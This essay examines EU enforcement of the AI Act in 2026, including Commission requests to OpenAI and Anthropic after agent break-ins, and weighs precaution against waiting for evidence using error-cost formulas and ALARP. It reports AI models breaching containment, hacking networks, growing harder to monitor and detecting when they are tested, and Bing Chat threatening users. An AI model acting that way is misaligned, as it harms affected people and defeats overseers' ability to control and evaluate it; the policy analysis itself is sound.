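On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

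Mätzler reports that these requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably comes from competition law, where a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for leaving it unanswered. The AI Act makes no such distinction and requires an answer. In practice the Commission seems willing to start gently. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with another one before the company faces a fine.

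The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers of the most advanced models stop people or AI from stealing those models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

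The requests about the break-ins came later. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

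The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests. The Commission says it asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It isn't clear whether the Commission sent all these questions in October or sent some of them in November.

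On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The July regulation sets no evidential threshold for opening proceedings, so opening them would not show that the Commission had found a breach. By early December, the Commission was not publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a measure or fined anyone.

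### What evidence the Commission seems to want

Most of the questions the Commission is known to have asked concern what the companies do rather than how dangerous their models are. They cover containment, outside evaluators, monitoring and changes in practice. The answers could help the Commission show that a company neglected its duties, which it must do to impose a fine. But they can't establish the serious and substantiated concern it needs to order mitigation, because that requires the Commission to test a model.

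The request for every containment breach goes further than incident reporting because it should also cover near misses. One escape could be bad luck, but 20 similar ones would suggest that the company's safeguards don't work and that it should have known. To judge how often a model escapes, the Commission would also need to know how many comparable tests went as planned.

The question about effects in the EU probably has a legal purpose. Mitigation requires a systemic risk "at Union level", and a European victim would also make it harder for the companies to argue that the Act didn't cover their tests. Answers to the question about changed practices could show whether a failure continued after 2 August. But a company that describes large improvements may be admitting that its earlier precautions were poor, while one that changed nothing has ignored an obvious warning. The Commission should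 be careful not to punish companies for describing improvements, or they will stop doing so.

So far the Commission depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. In a November letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and others urged it to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. The Commission can also check companies' answers without testing a model. Fortune reports that the Commission can interview company staff and has opened a confidential tool for whistleblowers, and Mätzler mentions a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. An engineer's memo from June warning that a test environment was leaking could be very strong evidence of negligence, because it would show what the company knew before the attack.

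## Should duties wait for better evidence?

When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, most of the harms it was meant to prevent were still plausible but uncertain. Critics, many of them in the AI industry, think duties should wait for firmer evidence. Defenders reply that firm evidence might come only once the damage is done. Much of this dispute is about which mistake would be worse, imposing unnecessary duties or acting too late. Philosophers of science were studying this kind of problem long before AI regulation.

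### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't accept or reject a hypothesis on the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A company that checks a drug for a lethal contaminant needs to be much surer of its result than one that checks belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

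In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while ignoring them all makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. An AI tester has the same choice when deciding how to count a test in which a model gets halfway into a computer network and stops.

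The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. EU law divides the work in roughly this way, with experts assessing a risk and politicians choosing how much of it to accept. But as Rudner had already pointed out, settling on a probability also requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Under the Code of Practice, however, the provider both estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it.

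### The cost of each mistake

A simple formula shows how the possible losses affect the evidence needed. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C1 the loss from acting against a harmless model, and C2 the loss from failing to act against a dangerous one.

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of not acting = p × C2

The two are equal when p reaches a threshold, p*:

p* = C1 / (C1 + C2)

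Above that threshold, acting is the better bet. Take an invented case in which a dangerous model would do €10 billion of damage. Evaluating the model costs €2 million:

p* = 2 million / (2 million + 10 billion) ≈ 0.02%

Withholding it for a year costs €2 billion, half in the company's lost profits and half in benefits that users miss:

p* = 2 billion / (2 billion + 10 billion) ≈ 17%

So a probability of one in 5,000 is enough to justify the evaluation, but withholding the model requires a probability of about one in six. Whether there is enough evidence to regulate AI therefore depends on which duty the evidence is meant to support.

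Under the formula, if the possible damage were €10 trillion, a probability of 0.02% would be enough reason to withhold the model, so anyone who could imagine a large enough catastrophe could justify almost any ban. The EU courts' rule against purely hypothetical risks prevents this by requiring some scientific support, however severe the possible damage.

### What if nobody knows the probability?

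The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster caused by artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that estimates of the probability of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the figure. That leaves the judgment of forecasters, whose record on ordinary events doesn't show that they are good at predicting extremely rare ones.

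A government shouldn't restrict a model because a survey of experts produced an average extinction risk of, say, 5%. But most of what Article 55 covers is far less extreme, and for cyberattacks there are now real cases to learn from. Inaction also relies on an uncertain estimate. A lawmaker who refuses to require the €2 million evaluation has to believe that the danger is less likely than one in 5,000, and a lack of data is a poor reason for such confidence.

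It often isn't necessary to agree on a single probability. If informed people put the danger anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the same invented figures give these results:

| Duty | Cost if the model is harmless | Threshold | Worth it between 0.1% and 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | €2 million | 0.02% | Yes, throughout the range |
| Delay release to add safeguards | €200 million | 2% | Depends on the probability |
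| Withhold the model for a year | €2 billion | 17% | No, throughout the range |

People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree about testing. This won't persuade a sceptic who considers the range of estimates arbitrary, and somebody has to choose which ones to include. For a harm like an AI-assisted pandemic, the damage would be almost as hard to estimate as the probability.

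In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe a way to rely less on prediction. They write that we may know that models help with some hacking tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy. They present a guide by three researchers that advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the ability to adapt. A hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is safer whatever the probability of an AI-assisted attack. But governments have limited money, so they still need a rough idea of the danger to decide how many hospitals to prepare.

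### The case for waiting

#### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which the Commission had published eight days earlier. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act's scope, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kaplan also said that the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports.

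The complaint about legal uncertainty is partly right, because the Code largely leaves the provider and, later, the AI Office to decide what terms like "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean. But Article 55 is even vaguer, and it binds Meta whether or not Meta signs the Code. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up the clearest available account of how to comply. This uncertainty justifies writing a better code, but it doesn't justify waiting for more evidence about the harms.

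The complaint about scope concerns what the Commission may ask for under the Act, which evidence about the harms can't settle. Only the claim about slower progress bears directly on whether to wait, because it concerns what is lost by acting needlessly. It could be a strong argument, but weighing it requires an estimate of how long the Code delays a typical model and what users lose from the delay. OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion a week earlier and saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe.

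#### The two-year pause

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives sought a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. The Decoder reports that Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year delay of the Act and that the Commission declined.

A pause until August 2027 would have been in force during the break-ins of 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no duty under the Act to assess the risk of such behaviour in their released models. However, the Act did not prevent the break-ins, and both companies published much of what is known about them before the Commission sent any formal request. People would probably have learned a good deal about loss of control even under a pause, but the companies would have decided what to disclose, and a company whose models behave badly in a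 less visible way might have published nothing.

#### The charge of regulating speculation

Some critics argue that the evidence is too thin to justify new rules. Casper and colleagues collect several examples, two of them from the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, asking for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted new rules only once people understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought the discussion still relied on research questions and hypotheticals.

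It is reasonable to ask about marginal risk, and the AI Act similarly limits systemic risk to dangers "specific" to high-impact capabilities. But researchers can only measure what a model adds by testing people or software with and without it, and before release the developer usually controls access to the model. Casado's argument therefore supports a duty to evaluate models, even if it counts against a duty to withhold them.

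The charge no longer applies to cyberattacks, for which there are now documented cases, but it is still partly valid for biological weapons.

By October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was making a different argument. He told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). He concedes that there will be harm but claims that the benefits are worth it. This is a more honest basis for debate than a demand for proof, because people can ask how much harm to expect and who will suffer it. But an argument for tolerating known harm doesn't justify stopping the search for harm that is still unknown.

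### The case against waiting

#### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, but researchers need time to find out how they affect society. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

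Waiting longer won't automatically produce better evidence, because research lags behind the models. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A study that takes a year from first test to publication therefore describes models far behind the current ones. Pre-release test results also don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

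The report makes no policy recommendations, and its dilemma is that acting early may entrench a bad rule while waiting may allow harm. The EU's compute threshold has not kept pace with the models, which shows that entrenchment is a real danger. But a threshold that catches too many models mostly causes unnecessary testing and paperwork, and the Commission can correct it. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The case for early action is therefore strongest where a premature rule would be easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent.

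#### Evidence that nobody has a reason to collect

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence first can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can count a model's openly racist answers fairly easily, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to detect and can survive training that removes the obvious kind.

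They also warn against taking comfort from a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine flights without a disaster sounds reassuring, but by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight:

1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

Companies may have a legal reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help the other side in court. A company that heeds such warnings will have fewer documents about its model's dangers, and critics can cite that gap as a lack of evidence. This is probably the best argument Casper and colleagues make, because it explains why the missing evidence may never appear unless the law requires it.

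Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and show that some recent statements about AI closely resemble this. But by 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which the industry was disputing, whereas the evidence on AI-assisted pandemics is thin. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but the company may still be right.

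#### The Commission's own advisers

On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisors and its ethics body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued a joint statement on AI. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), but it doesn't have to follow the advice.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends keeping existing legislation intact despite external pressure and enforcing the AI Act effectively. It proposes that the pace of development depend on the risk, so lower-risk uses could advance quickly, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. It also calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies that make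 it.

The emphasis on reversibility makes sense because, as in *Pfizer*, society can't use later evidence to correct an irreversible mistake. But a rule that depends on risk needs someone to establish how risky a model is, and the companies currently know most about that. The recommendation to build independent evaluation capacity may therefore matter more than the one about pace. The groups also want people to learn from near misses, which the Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover.

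### Duties that produce the evidence

Much of the dispute is easier to resolve once lawmakers distinguish between investigating a danger and restricting a product. Casper and colleagues use the terms "process regulation" for rules about how developers work, such as a duty to assess risks, and "substantive regulation" for limits on what they may do with their models. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

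They list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including model registration, internal and external risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had adopted nine of these and partly adopted another five, more than any of the other six jurisdictions they examined. The one policy it had not adopted at all would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Independent assessment was among the five partly adopted policies, and the Code has since come to normally require its signatories to use external evaluators.

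Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers are usually cast as opponents of Casper and colleagues, but the two groups hold similar views. In 2024, Bommasani's group argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, but also called for evaluations, monitoring and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that the article left the role of regulators unspecified and didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of the 17. In a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it. The two groups have little left to disagree about in principle, at least for duties that only require a company to investigate and report.

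#### What a test is worth

The 0.02% threshold overstates the value of evaluation, because a test prevents no harm by itself. That value depends on how accurate the test is and what happens after a bad result. In the invented example, suppose the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The test catches half of all dangerous models but also fails 5% of harmless ones. If a model fails, the company withholds it for a year.

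Without the test, the company should release the model, because the expected harm is lower than the expected cost of withholding it:

release: 5% × €10 billion = €500 million

withhold: 95% × €2 billion = €1.9 billion

With the test, the expected cost has three parts:

missed dangers: 5% × 50% × €10 billion = €250 million

false alarms: 95% × 5% × €2 billion = €95 million

the test itself: €2 million

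The total is €347 million, so a test costing €2 million saves about €153 million on average. But if the chance of danger were below about 2%, the test would do more harm than good, because false alarms would keep too many harmless models off the market. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one the simple formula gives.

The result changes if a failed test leads first to a more careful one. If the second test cost €10 million and reliably identified the false alarms, testing would be worthwhile at probabilities of about 0.05% or higher. Critics therefore have reason to worry that testing duties will turn into bans, and the answer is to investigate in stages.

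The Act mostly puts gathering evidence before restricting models. In the August requests that Mätzler describes, the Commission asked companies for information without restricting any model, and it has to carry out its own evaluation before it can order mitigation. The Code can be stricter, because signatories must take precautions even when they can't tell whether a risk is acceptable. The need for evidence supports the duties to evaluate and report, but it can't by itself justify the duty to take precautions. That duty is justified only if the harm is serious enough or likely enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a needless delay.

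### As low as reasonably practicable

Engineers use an established principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), to decide how much to spend on reducing an uncertain danger. A company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. ALARP applies to risks that fall between those so bad that no benefit justifies them and those so small that nobody needs to act.

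In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Fabian Teichmann uses the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to connect precaution with proportionality. He places the AI systems that the Act bans, such as government social scoring, in the intolerable category. He puts high-risk systems in the middle category, where the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and most ordinary software at the bottom.

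Teichmann writes mainly about AI systems, but the idea can be extended to models. Imagine a safeguard that reduces the chance of a €10 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. It prevents an average of €40 million in harm:

(0.5% − 0.1%) × €10 billion = €40 million

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would require the safeguard only if it cost less than its €40 million benefit. Under ALARP, the company can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times the benefit, the company would have to pay up to €120 million. This favours safety when the estimates are doubtful, but it doesn't require a company to eliminate every risk at any price.

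ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is probably the most sensible standard for mitigation duties that apply before the science is settled. But it needs some estimate of how much a safeguard helps, and nobody has a good one for loss of control. It is even harder to apply to fundamental rights. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms like bias or lost privacy, so somebody has to make a political and ethical judgment about how much is acceptable.

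### Is it precaution if the company sets the limit?

Under the Code, the company is the first to judge what level of risk is acceptable. Some critics would say that letting a company choose this level is not precaution at all, because precaution in EU law means that a public authority decides how much protection people get.

The error-cost formula shows why this matters. In the example of withholding a model for a year, the company loses €1 billion in profits and its users lose another €1 billion in benefits. If the model caused €10 billion of damage, the company might pay only 1% of it, or €100 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. A company that considered only its own money would use a very different threshold from the one that suits society:

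society: 2 billion / (2 billion + 10 billion) ≈ 17%

company: 1 billion / (1 billion + 0.1 billion) ≈ 91%

Such a company would release a model it thought was more likely than not to cause a disaster. Real companies also care about their reputations, their employees and, presumably, other people. But the calculation shows how far apart the two thresholds can be even when everyone is honest about the evidence.

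The Code requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the process works, as the European Commission explains in its report on risk responsibilities. The provider must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a sales department to overrule the safety team unnoticed. But an internal auditor mainly checks whether the company has kept to its own risk limit, which may still expose everyone else to far too much risk.

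Even defenders of the Code want regulators to set risk limits eventually. In his AI Frontiers article, Henry Papadatos contrasts the Code with American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He accepts that regulators can't yet set such thresholds for every AI risk, because methods for managing these risks are too immature.

The critics can be right about who should choose the acceptable level of risk even though an official figure for the acceptable probability of an AI-assisted pandemic would be mostly guesswork in 2026. The Commission could publish a few minimum limits based on things testers can measure. For example, it could bar companies from releasing the weights of a model that reliably breaks into well-defended networks. It could set these limits cautiously and revise them as evidence arrives. Until it does something like this, the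 critics are largely right about the limits, but not about the duty to investigate, which applies whatever level of risk a company is willing to accept.
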